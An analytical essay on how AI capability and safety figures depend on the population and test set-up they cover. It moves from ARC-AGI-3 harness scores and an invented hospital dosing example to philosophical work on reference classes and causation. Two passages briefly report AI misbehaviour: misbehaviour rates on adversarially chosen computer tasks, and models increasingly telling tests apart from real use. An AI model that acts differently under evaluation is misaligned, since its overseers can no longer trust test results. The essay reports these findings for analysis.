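# Reference populations for reporting AI capability and safety claims

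## What a capability or safety claim is about

The reference population of a claim about an AI system is the set of tasks, users and conditions that the claim covers. Capability claims concern what a system can do, or how often it succeeds at a kind of task. Safety claims concern how often, or under what conditions, a system does harm or helps someone else do it. Both usually reach the public as a single percentage. That percentage might be a share of the questions in a fixed test that every system takes under the same conditions, or a share of the requests people send once the system is in use, which may contain typos, explain a problem only partly or be written in the user's second language. The two percentages can differ a great deal, and the people who build and test these systems disagree about which one to publish.

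### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests for AI, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, the language model that OpenAI began to release the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the tasks in one set-up and 99.9% on the same tasks in another.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks are small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, and players must work out the rules and the aim by making moves. Both of Astra's scores come from a set of 55 games that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the credit for each level on the number of moves a middling successful human player took, divided by the number the model took, and squares that ratio. A model that needs 100 moves where the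 human needed 10 earns 1% for the level. Later levels carry more weight than early ones, and the final score is the plain average over games. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games, whatever the set-up.

The two runs differed in the harness, the software around a model that feeds it tasks, manages its context (the text the model receives at each step) and runs its tools. A model in the narrow sense is a trained network, a large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. It keeps nothing from one request to the next, so it has information about its earlier moves only if the harness supplies it. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the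 model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations by replacing old material with a summary.

The dispute over these features began in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that, with the bare interface, the harness discarded all of Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the early moves from which Sol might have learnt the rules. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as much output.

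For Astra, ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The harnesses differ by about 36 points when both use the top effort setting and by about 80 when both use the low one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Oddly, in the Standard column Astra scores higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Chance may account for some of that, because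 ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each evaluation once rather than average over repeats.

Each of these twelve numbers measures Astra together with the software that ran it on the games. The lower headline figure is not a score for the model alone either, even though it came from a setup with less software. Any setup needs a way to send the model each frame, carry out its move, and handle old text, and deleting the model's reasoning is as much a design decision as keeping it.

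ARC Prize has changed its position on harnesses. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation kept them off its official leaderboard, partly because their effect varied so much. On a variant of one game, a specially engineered harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%, while on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. By September the foundation was calling its own bare set-up a harness too, and it now reports both conditions under separate labels. Before then, François Chollet, one of its founders, had distinguished between kinds of set-up in a reply that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers general settings that any customer can use fair, and harnesses made for the benchmark unfair. He grants that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but accepts this as long as everyone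 reports the settings and the cost.

A capability claim can mislead when it omits the test set-up. OpenAI wrote on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and its table listed 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness settings, while Sol had run with the Standard harness. TNW, which admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mixed comparison, gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% and 7.8%. A reader who took the table at face value would credit Astra with a 92-point improvement over Sol, but the matched comparison supports 55 points.

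Safety figures depend on the set-up in the same way. The same launch page reports how often models misbehave on computer tasks that OpenAI's testers selected adversarially, to provoke misbehaviour. Sol's rate was 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with AutoReview, a safeguard in OpenAI's Codex product that can refuse an action the model proposes. Astra's rate was 2.4% on its own and 1.8% with AutoReview. Sol's rate was therefore about nine times Astra's without the safeguard, but a little over twice Astra's with it. Because of how the tasks were selected, none of the four rates is an estimate of how often a customer would see such behaviour in ordinary use.

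### The dosing example

The test setting is the fixed set of prompts, tools, scoring rule, harness and effort level used to evaluate a system. The deployment population is all the requests, users and conditions that a system encounters in use over a stated period. Changing only the tasks can also change a score. Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, with the official harness both times.

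The dosing example, an invented case, isolates this effect. A hospital group is choosing between two models for an assistant that will answer its staff's questions about medicine doses. Each request belongs to exactly one of three strata, where a stratum is a part of a population whose members share a stated feature. A long conversation in Portuguese, for example, counts under language.

| Stratum | Share of use | Harmful errors, Model A | Harmful errors, Model B |
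|---|---|---|---|
| Short English questions | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Long conversations | 30% | 6% | 3% |
| Questions in other languages | 10% | 15% | 3% |

To get the average over the whole population, multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of use and add up the results. For Model A that gives

0.60 × 2% + 0.30 × 6% + 0.10 × 15% = 1.2% + 1.8% + 1.5% = 4.5%.

Model B's overall rate is 3%, since it errs at the same rate in every language. In a thousand requests, Model A makes 45 harmful errors and Model B makes 30. Fifteen of Model A's errors, a third of its total, occur in the hundred requests in other languages, which make up a tenth of use.

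Now suppose the evaluator tests both models only on short English questions, which are quick to write and easy to mark. Model A has the lower error rate, 2% against 3%. That result is accurate for short English questions, but a hospital that relies on it will pick Model A, which makes half again as many harmful errors as Model B in the hospital's own use. Writing the same number of questions for each stratum doesn't fix this. It gives Model A an error rate of about 7.7%, the plain average of 2, 6 and 15, which describes a hospital where a third of all requests come in other languages. An evaluator who weights the strata equally has therefore chosen a population, perhaps without noticing. ARC-AGI-3's plain average over games also depends on such a choice.

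Then the hospital group opens clinics abroad. Short English questions fall to 30% of use, long conversations stay at 30%, and questions in other languages rise to 40%. Model A's average error rate becomes 0.6% + 1.8% + 6.0% = 8.4%, nearly double what it was. The increase comes entirely from the change in proportions, since the model's weights, the harness and the error rate in each stratum are the same as before. A deployment population therefore needs a stated period.

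The invented shift is large, but considerable real shifts are also possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half of people use AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If those low rates rise, the mix of languages that a widely used assistant receives will probably change.

### Population, summary and evidence

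Two people can give different error rates for Model A and both be right if they have different populations in mind. Suppose a nurse is about to type a dosing question in Portuguese and wonders how far to trust the answer. Her question belongs to the class of all requests, where Model A errs 4.5% of the time, and also to the class of questions in other languages, where it errs 15% of the time. Each is a possible reference class, meaning a set of cases whose frequency is applied to a further case. If she is told only that "Model A makes harmful errors 4.5% of the time", she has to guess which class the speaker meant. The speaker can prevent this by indexing the claim, which means stating the population and conditions it covers, for example "in this hospital group's app, over its first year, across all requests in the proportions 60, 30 and 10".

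There are two main views on which population a published claim should use. Some people favour a uniform test setting, with the same tasks, prompts, tools and scoring for every system. They value it for comparing models and tracking progress over time, because differences in score then cannot come from differences in set-up. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for this purpose. Others favour the deployment population, with each kind of request counted in proportion to its use. They value it for forecasting, such as how many harmful errors a hospital should expect next year, and so for deciding whether to install a system at all.

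OpenAI leans towards the second answer when it recommends comparing models under the settings that best match real use. The Provider Adapter brings the software conditions closer to those of OpenAI's products, but the tasks are still 55 puzzle games, which ARC Prize itself cautions do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

People who agree on the population can still summarise it in different ways. Model A's average rate in the original mix is 4.5%. Its worst-stratum rate, the highest rate in any of the three strata, is 15%, and a hospital that owes every patient a minimum standard of care may judge the model by that rate instead. A possibility claim is weaker than a claim about either rate. "Model A can give a harmful dose" is true if the model does so once, anywhere in the population, and the same is true of Model B.

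Reports on real systems switch between these summaries with little warning. On a benchmark of reverse-engineering tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The 88.0% is an average success rate. The 99.2% is close to a possibility claim, because it counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts worked. Claims about people can shift in the same way. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of its games, based on a rule that at least two of the ten people who tried a game had to finish it. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. These figures don't conflict, because the first concerns whether anyone finished and the second how efficiently a typical person played. But a model that scores 60% looks weak next to the first figure and impressive next to the second.

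Even if everyone agrees on the deployment population and on the average, estimating that average from the available evidence requires a linking assumption, which is whatever must hold for a result in the test setting to carry over to use. A hospital that samples last year's requests has to assume that next year's will resemble them. Every test also relies on the system behaving in use as it did under test. That assumption is less safe than it was, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between testing and use. A hospital that has only the short English results, 2% for Model A and 3% for Model B, has to assume that length and language don't affect the error rate. This is true for Model B but badly wrong for Model A, and testing with more short English questions would not reveal the difference.

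## The reference class problem and proposed rules for choosing a class

Philosophers call the step from a published rate to a single case direct inference, or the statistical syllogism. It takes the share of Fs that are G as the chance that a particular F is G. Thorn's example in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* is a neighbour's dog called Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, the chance that Flint has fleas is 5%. Insurers and weather forecasters make the same inference, as does a nurse who reads that Model A makes harmful errors on 4.5% of requests and concludes that the next answer it gives her has a 4.5% chance of being harmful.

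But Flint is also a dachshund, a small-breed dog and a brown dog, and fleas may be more common in some of these groups than in others. The nurse has the same trouble. Suppose her request is a long conversation in Portuguese. The hospital's table counts it under language, but it is still a long conversation. Suppose also that the hospital has checked 1,000 requests in the original mix, that four of the hundred in other languages were long, and that Model A made a harmful error on one of those four. Her request then falls into at least four classes:

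| Class | Requests checked | Harmful errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Long conversations, any language | 304 | 19 | 6.3% |
| Other languages, any length | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Long conversations in other languages | 4 | 1 | 25% |

All of these counts are correct. The last class fits her case best but provides almost no evidence, because one error in four is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate from under 1% to about 80%. The reference class problem is how to decide which of these rates, if any, she should use.

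### Venn's problem and Reichenbach's rule

John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In Venn's example, an Englishman with tuberculosis is thinking of moving to Madeira. Nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living there, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite decisions about whether he should move.

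Courts also face this problem. In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) discusses the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at New York's JFK airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total for all eight. Nobody had weighed the first seven loads, so the estimate came from data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK in the same period. Critics asked why the estimate used that class rather than all smugglers at JFK or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, who presumably carry no heroin.

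In 1949, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, and most later proposals start from this rule. Thorn restates it as two principles. The first is that knowing the rate in a class that contains the case gives a reason to adopt that rate for the case. The second is that knowing a different rate in a subclass that also contains the case cancels that reason.

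The rule works well when the known classes nest inside one another. For a nurse with a short question in Portuguese, the class of requests in other languages sits inside the class of all requests and has plenty of data, so she should expect an error rate of 15% rather than 4.5%. Narrowing also makes forecasts more accurate on average. If a harmful error counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, forecasting 4.5% for every request gives an average squared error of about 0.0430, while forecasting each stratum's own rate gives about 0.0414.

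The narrowest possible class, though, contains only the case itself. The court that first sentenced Shonubi in effect used a class containing only him when it multiplied the 427.7 grams from his last trip by eight, and an appeal court threw the sentence out for lack of specific evidence. Reichenbach's demand for reliable statistics should rule out such classes, but he did not say how much data makes a statistic reliable.

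Henry Kyburg, another philosopher of probability, proposed a fix that treats knowledge of a rate as a range. A narrower class displaces a broader one only if the range for the broader class falls at least partly outside the range for the narrower one. In Thorn's illustration, 25% of Californians have a degree, but the share among southern Californians is known only to lie between 10% and 40%. Because 25% falls within that range, it remains the figure to use for a person from Los Angeles. By the same reasoning, the nurse's four cases, whose range runs from under 1% to about 80%, do not displace the 15% for other languages. Thorn thinks Kyburg's condition allows some inferences that it should block, but it explains why a tiny sample shouldn't override a large one merely because it is more specific.

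Choosing the narrowest class has a second problem that more data would not fix. Thorn considers the class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve. This class is narrower than the class of dogs, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but nobody should use it to predict how long Flint will live. An evaluator could build an equally useless class from the nurse's request and every Portuguese conversation that Model A got wrong. Any rule therefore needs to specify which properties may define a class.

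### Salmon's homogeneous classes

In *Statistical Explanation*, Wesley Salmon (1971) began with the broadest class and divided it only by statistically relevant properties. Within a class A, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if the rate of B among members with C differs from the rate in A as a whole. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives the example of birth control pills, which are irrelevant for men because taking them makes no difference to whether a man gets pregnant. Dividing a class by an irrelevant property leaves the rate unchanged and gives each subclass fewer cases from which to estimate it.

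Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, gives the formal definition. Let the properties C₁, …, Cₖ divide A so that each member of A has exactly one of them. The division is a relevant partition with respect to B if, for at least one i,

P(B | A and Cᵢ) ≠ P(B | A).

A class A is homogeneous with respect to B if it has no relevant partition. Salmon means this objectively, so a class that has a relevant partition isn't homogeneous even if nobody has found that partition yet. On his account, the right reference class for a case is the broadest homogeneous class that contains it.

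*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) includes a story that shows how a careless choice of property can do harm. At the Cosmos Club in Washington, a white woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's few Black members, and most of its attendants were Black. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so the share of attendants among people out of uniform was zero, whatever their race. Once a guest classified people by uniform, race would add no information about who was an attendant.

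In the dosing example, Model B has a 3% error rate in every stratum. Judging by the table, the whole population is therefore homogeneous for Model B, and 3% is the right figure for every nurse. For Model A, the same population splits into at least three classes. A population is homogeneous only with respect to a particular outcome, so a division that is useful for one model may be unnecessary for another.

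Salmon's definition needs a restriction on the properties that may divide a class. Otherwise an evaluator could split Model A's requests into those that end in a harmful error and those that don't. The error rates would be 100% and 0%, so the partition would be relevant, and no class would be homogeneous unless all or none of its members had the outcome. Salmon borrowed a first restriction from the mathematician Richard von Mises, who required that each case be selected without using its own outcome, for example by taking every third case or every case that follows two errors in a row. But for any sequence of outcomes, some list of positions happens to match the errors exactly. The logician Alonzo Church excluded such accidental matches by admitting only selections that an algorithm could compute.

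This solves the mathematical problem, but real events raise another. Salmon imagines a town newspaper, the Centerville Gazette, that reports each fatal accident the next day. An issue dated two days before such a report always appears the day before an accident, so this property sharply separates dangerous days from safe ones. But it is no use to anyone about to cross the road, because it depends on a later report. The hospital's equivalent would be a stratum of requests about which a nurse later filed a complaint. Its error rate would be high, but a nurse can't know beforehand whether her request belongs there.

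It is doubtful that any interesting class passes Salmon's test. Lehman, in *Statistical Explanation*, objects that scientific explanations cannot in general satisfy the requirement. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*, discusses the view that there are no objectively homogeneous classes. If every event has a sufficient cause, a complete enough description always makes the rate 0 or 1. Salmon's own examples of a possible exception come from radioactive decay. Roth and Tolbert add that no finite amount of data can verify homogeneity, because it is a claim about every possible partition.

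An evaluator can divide by every property she knows to be relevant, which Salmon in later work called epistemic homogeneity. For the nurse, this leads back to the difficult cell. Language and length are both relevant to Model A's error rate, so she should divide by both, which leaves her with four cases. Thorn notes that Salmon's rule and Reichenbach's give similar results here, since both require anyone who learns that a subclass has a different rate to use that subclass.

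### Two classes, neither inside the other

Without a rate for long conversations in other languages, the nurse has only the 6.3% rate for long conversations and the 15% rate for other languages, and neither class contains the other. Roth and Tolbert use Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's version of an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten pay. Ten attendees are boy scouts, nine of whom pay, and three are Canadians, two of whom pay. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on everyone there, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

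With these numbers, Alfred must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer belongs to both groups, and Alfred is the only person who does. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would work as intended, and the counts would give no reason to favour the scouts over the Canadians.

Reichenbach advised forming no judgement in such cases, which avoids error but doesn't help a nurse who has to decide whether to look the dose up. But Thorn thinks that if one class has a rate of 0.4 and the other 0.6, and no other frequencies are available, it is reasonable to conclude that the chance lies between the two. By this reasoning, the nurse would put her risk between about 6% and 15%.

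That range is probably too low, because length and language may both make errors more likely. Compared with the 2% error rate for short English questions, length adds about 4 percentage points and another language adds about 13. Adding both effects to the 2% gives an estimate of 19% for long conversations in other languages. But length also triples the error rate and another language multiplies it by 7.5, so multiplying the effects gives 45%. Both estimates are above the range, and both methods can reproduce the figures for the larger groups. One error in four cases is too little data to choose between them.

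### Hájek's argument that every interpretation is affected

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main accounts of probability all have versions of the reference class problem. Philosophers used to treat it as a defect only of frequentism, the view that a probability is a relative frequency.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, which depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it varies with the evidence and the language used to describe it. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result. But "Model A answering in Portuguese" and "Model A in a long conversation" are different descriptions of a set-up, and the tendency may differ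 between them. On the subjective interpretation, a probability is someone's degree of belief. If the nurse's beliefs only have to be coherent, she escapes the problem, but then she need not worry, whatever the record of past errors. If her beliefs must match known frequencies, she has to know which frequencies to use. Hájek objects that the versions of these interpretations that escape the problem leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions.

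Hájek then separates two questions. The first is what the probability of a harmful answer is. He answers that there is no single probability, because probability is always conditional on something. There is one probability given that the conversation is in Portuguese and another given that it is long. This is the philosophical case for indexing a claim, and it explains why 6.3% and 15% don't contradict each other. The second question is which of these conditional probabilities the nurse should act on, and Hájek concedes that this question remains open.

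Some replies accept the argument. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on Hájek and concludes that reinterpreting probabilities as degrees of belief solves nothing by itself, because we still need to work out which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs. *The propensity theory* (2007), from the same issue of *Synthese* as Hájek's article, claims to solve the problem for propensities by restating the theory in terms of Judea Pearl's approach to causation.

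Thorn objects that critics of direct inference tend to describe the conflict between classes and stop there, as if that showed that no rule could settle it. He also argues that Hájek's doubts depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. Buchholz disputes a smaller point, Hájek's complaint that "reliable statistics" is hopelessly vague. He replies that sample size is an important part of reliability and that, where the aim is prediction, data are reliable to the extent that they lead to accurate predictions. I think Thorn's objection is logically fair, but it doesn't help the nurse much, because he largely sets aside the case of two overlapping classes with no data on the overlap.

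### Roth and Tolbert on many predictions at once

A hospital has an advantage over the nurse because it handles thousands of requests. Roth and Tolbert, a computer scientist and a philosopher, separate the individual reference class problem, which concerns a single forecast, from the problem at scale, which concerns a whole system of forecasts. They accept that data cannot solve the individual problem, but they argue that large numbers make the problem at scale easier, even though one might expect thousands of arbitrary choices to make it harder.

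A predictor is any rule that gives every case a probability. The two analysts each have a predictor for Model A's errors, and their forecasts differ on long conversations in other languages. A predictor is consistent with a class, to within a tolerance ε, if its average forecast over the class is within ε of the rate observed there. The problem at scale arises when two predictors are consistent with every class that anyone has checked, but their forecasts differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of the population.

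The argument that this state of affairs cannot last goes as follows.

1. Collect all the cases on which the two forecasts differ by more than ε, and separate those where the first predictor is higher from those where the second is. (If the two kinds stayed together, high and low forecasts could cancel out and hide the disagreement.) At least one of the two groups makes up ε/2 or more of the population.
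2. Within that group the average forecasts are more than ε apart. The observed rate is a single number, so it can't be within ε/2 of both. At least one predictor is therefore wrong about the group by more than ε/2.
3. Shift the faulty predictor's forecasts for the group so that their average matches the observed rate. Its average squared error over the population, known as the Brier score, falls by roughly the group's share times the square of the miss.
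4. Look for a new disagreement and repeat. Each correction lowers the Brier score by at least an amount of the order of ε³, and the score cannot go below zero, so the process has to stop.

At the end, with high probability, both predictors are at least as accurate as they were at the start, and their predictions differ by more than ε for at most a fraction ε of the population.

Suppose that after the clinics open abroad, the hospital collects 1,000 long conversations in other languages and finds harmful errors in 300, or 30%. The two forecasts, 19% and 45%, were 26 points apart, so at least one had to be wrong by at least 13. The first was 11 points too low and the second 15 points too high, and the hospital can now correct both. It didn't need to decide in advance whether length or language was the proper reference class, because the disagreement between the forecasts showed which conversations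 to check.

Roth and Tolbert consider two predictors with a squared error of at most 0.1. They estimate that making the two agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, would take about 800 rounds and up to 34,000 data points. These figures omit the constant factors in the mathematical bounds, so they indicate only the rough scale. The amount of data needed does not grow with the number of features that describe each case, which helps when each case is a whole conversation.

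The theorem gives no guarantee for small groups. At a tolerance of 5%, two reconciled predictors may still disagree on 5% of cases. Long conversations in other languages make up only 0.4% of requests in the original mix, so the predictors could keep giving forecasts of 19% and 45% for them indefinitely. A hospital that cares about those patients has to sample their requests deliberately.

Two predictors can also agree and both be wrong. If both forecast 4.5% for every request, the procedure finds no disagreement to correct, even though both are badly wrong about Portuguese. The same kind of correction can make a predictor consistent with a chosen set of classes, a property called multicalibration, but somebody has to propose the classes. The argument also assumes a population from which to draw the data, and two predictors reconciled on short English questions may differ on everything else.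 For a published claim about an AI system, the choice of that population is often what is in dispute.

### Neural networks as a way out

Buchholz is more hopeful about the predictors themselves. The legal scholar Edward Cheng and the philosopher James Franklin had already treated the reference class problem as model selection, where choosing a class means choosing which variables to put into a statistical model. A model with too few variables misses relevant differences, while one with too many overfits, learning the quirks of its sample and predicting new cases badly. Cheng proposed a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, and Franklin proposed methods that pick out the relevant variables. Buchholz argues that both approaches fail when the data have more variables than cases, because any model simple enough to avoid overfitting must leave out variables that matter.

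Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of adjustable weights, often avoid this trade-off. They can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz relates this ability to the philosophers' criteria. Using many variables makes the class narrow, and having many cases makes the statistics reliable. Training also tends to find simple solutions that give irrelevant variables little or no weight, which he takes to approximate homogeneity. He concludes that networks can overcome the problem in some settings with very detailed data, but do no better than older methods in many others. For instance, training can stop at an inferior solution, and tiny changes to an input can make some networks give wrong answers.

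Roth and Tolbert reject even this, citing findings that networks of equal accuracy frequently disagree about individual cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training finds the right class. Their objection counts against a unique answer, but by a solution Buchholz means only a well-justified choice that may be correct. Still, a nurse who gets 12% from one network and 30% from another that is equally good on average is no better off than she was with the table.

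### Identical conditions and unequal items

A uniform test setting does not solve this problem, because Salmon's definition concerns the rate within every subdivision of a class, and holding the prompts, tools and scoring fixed does not make the tasks alike. With the engineered harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0.0% on the other. The average, about 49%, is a poor forecast for either game.

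A single overall score can't show how a model's chance of success differs between items. Suppose a model scores 50% on a hundred items. It may have an even chance on each item, or it may always solve the same fifty and never the rest. If it makes four independent attempts at each item, it will solve about 94 of them at least once in the first case, but still only 50 in the second. The 50% score is a sensible forecast for any item on the test only in the first case, because in the second the model's chance on each item is either 0% or 100%.

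Real results usually fall somewhere in between. On OpenAI's reverse-engineering tasks, Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. If every task had the same 88% chance of success and the attempts were independent, Astra would fail all four attempts on about 0.02% of tasks. It actually failed all four on 0.8%, nearly forty times as many. This suggests that some tasks were much harder for Astra than the rest, but it is weak evidence, because 0.8% of a small benchmark could be just one or two tasks.

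## Causal claims about mixed populations

A rate describes how often something happens in a class, but "Model B is safer than Model A" is a causal claim, like "smoking causes lung cancer". It means that using Model B instead of Model A makes harmful errors less likely. Choosing the right class does not settle whether such a claim is true, because the effect may be large for some members of the class, small for others and reversed for a few. In the 1980s philosophers of science argued over what a causal claim means when the effect varies in this way.

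They started from the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect. If C is smoking and E is lung cancer, then C causes E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not-C).

Comparing overall rates between two groups can mislead. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, imagines that smokers are less likely than non-smokers to have contact with asbestos. Smokers might then get less lung cancer overall, even though smoking raises the risk among people exposed to asbestos and among people who are not. Asbestos exposure would be a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison because it is more common in one group.

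In 1979 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed comparing smokers with non-smokers who share all the other causes of cancer, except any that smoking itself brings about. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving pollutants in the lungs, comparing people with equally polluted lungs would hide its effect.

### Unanimity and the fair sample

Each combination of the other causes is a background context. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the contexts, Cartwright's test is that

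P(E | C and Kᵢ) > P(E | not-C and Kᵢ) for every i.

This requirement, called the contextual unanimity thesis, is very strict. Weinberger points out in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that striking a match does nothing where there is no oxygen, so by this test striking matches does not cause them to light. It does count as a cause under Brian Skyrms's weaker version, in which a cause must raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and lower it in none.

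Ellery Eells, who developed the theory partly with Elliott Sober, called a causal factor positive if it raises the probability of the effect in every context, negative if it lowers that probability in every context, neutral if it makes no difference in any context, and mixed otherwise.

John Dupré rejected unanimity in 1984 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* retells. In it, a very rare gene makes carriers who smoke less likely to get lung cancer than carriers who don't. Smoking then does not cause lung cancer under either version of unanimity, because there is a context in which it lowers the risk. Yet hardly anyone who learnt of the gene would stop saying that smoking causes lung cancer.

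Dupré's alternative is that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in a fair sample, one with the same mix of relevant features as the population. In symbols,

Σᵢ P(E | C and Kᵢ) × P(Kᵢ) > Σᵢ P(E | not-C and Kᵢ) × P(Kᵢ).

Each side is a weighted average over the contexts. Suppose one person in a thousand carries the gene, and smoking lowers a carrier's risk from 1% to 0.5% but raises everyone else's from 1% to 12%. The left side is about 11.99% and the right side is 1%, so smoking easily meets the condition.

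The weights are the same on both sides. P(Kᵢ) is the share of the whole population, not just of smokers, that is in context Kᵢ. Even if smokers are rarely exposed to asbestos, the formula gives the asbestos context its full weight in the smokers' average, which removes the distortion in Hitchcock's example.

### The exchange between Dupré and Eells

Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, restates his objection as a problem about evidence. Even if smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by twelve on average, it could still protect a small minority because of their constitution. Under unanimity, one such minority would make "smoking causes lung cancer" false. Since nobody can rule out such a minority, nobody would have good reason to believe the claim, and the tobacco industry's apologists would be vindicated.

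In *Probabilistic Causality*, the 1987 reply to which Dupré was responding, Eells argues that a causal claim relates a cause, an effect and a population, and that the objection leaves out the population. Smoking is a positive cause of lung cancer among people without the gene, a negative cause among carriers, and a mixed cause in the population as a whole. All three statements can be true together. Hájek's later answer to the reference class problem, that a probability is always conditional on something, is similar in form.

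Dupré agrees that a causal claim needs a population, but argues that unanimity makes the population impossible to identify. A researcher could not say whom "smoking causes lung cancer" covers until she had found every factor that reverses the effect. With n relevant factors, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ contexts to check. Thirty-one factors, which Dupré thinks quite likely for heart attacks, give more than two billion contexts, comparable with the human population. Many contexts would contain one person or nobody. No one can check the empty contexts, but if only the occupied ones count, the birth of a single baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

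Eells also objected to averages. Suppose smoking makes heart attacks less likely among people who exercise and more likely among people who don't. By Dupré's test, whether smoking causes heart attacks then depends on how many people exercise. Dupré accepts this. Smoking might have protected the heart if human biochemistry had been different, and he sees no reason why habits should matter less than biochemistry. He is surely right for forecasting, at least, since the number of heart attacks that smoking adds or prevents would change if more people took up exercise.

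Eells also suspected Dupré of confusing how people discover causes with what causation is. Dupré answers that a controlled experiment is the clearest example of good evidence for a cause, and that it reveals only an average effect. He concludes that on the unanimity view, an experiment gives no information about a population's causal tendencies. This goes too far. As he concedes in a footnote, a higher average among the treated shows that the treatment does not prevent the effect throughout, and that it promotes the effect in some population or other. But it is still awkward for a theory of causes if a well-run trial can establish so little.

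Eells called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". If so, Dupré replied, "perhaps it is God who owes us an apology".

### Whether probability raising was the right question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as being about the word "cause". Dupré and Eells agree about which factors are relevant to lung cancer and could agree on every number in the formulas. Dupré's usage is closer to ordinary speech, while Eells's allows more precise statements. Eells did use the average in a 1991 book, where he proposed the difference between the two sides of Dupré's inequality as a measure of a factor's "average degree of causal significance".

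Weinberger thinks the argument arose from conflating two problems, confounding and variation in effects. Eells demanded unanimity partly because it guards against confounding. But causal graphs show that the two problems are separate. A causal graph has an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. The comparison between smokers and non-smokers is confounded if the graph also links smoking to cancer through a common cause, such as a job that encourages smoking and exposes workers to asbestos. An analyst can block that link by comparing people with the same job. The remaining difference is the effect of smoking on those people, and the analyst need not assume that this effect is positive or the same for everyone.

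In Weinberger's example, exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points for people with a family history of it and by 10 points for others. If a quarter of the population has that history, the average effect is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 points. A random sample will give this figure, within sampling error, even if nobody has recorded the family histories. The effect differs between populations because their members differ, and Weinberger sees no puzzle in that. He gives Dupré little credit, though, because Dupré relied on the term "fair sample" and never explained confounding. A sample balanced for every known cause can still be unbalanced for an unknown one.

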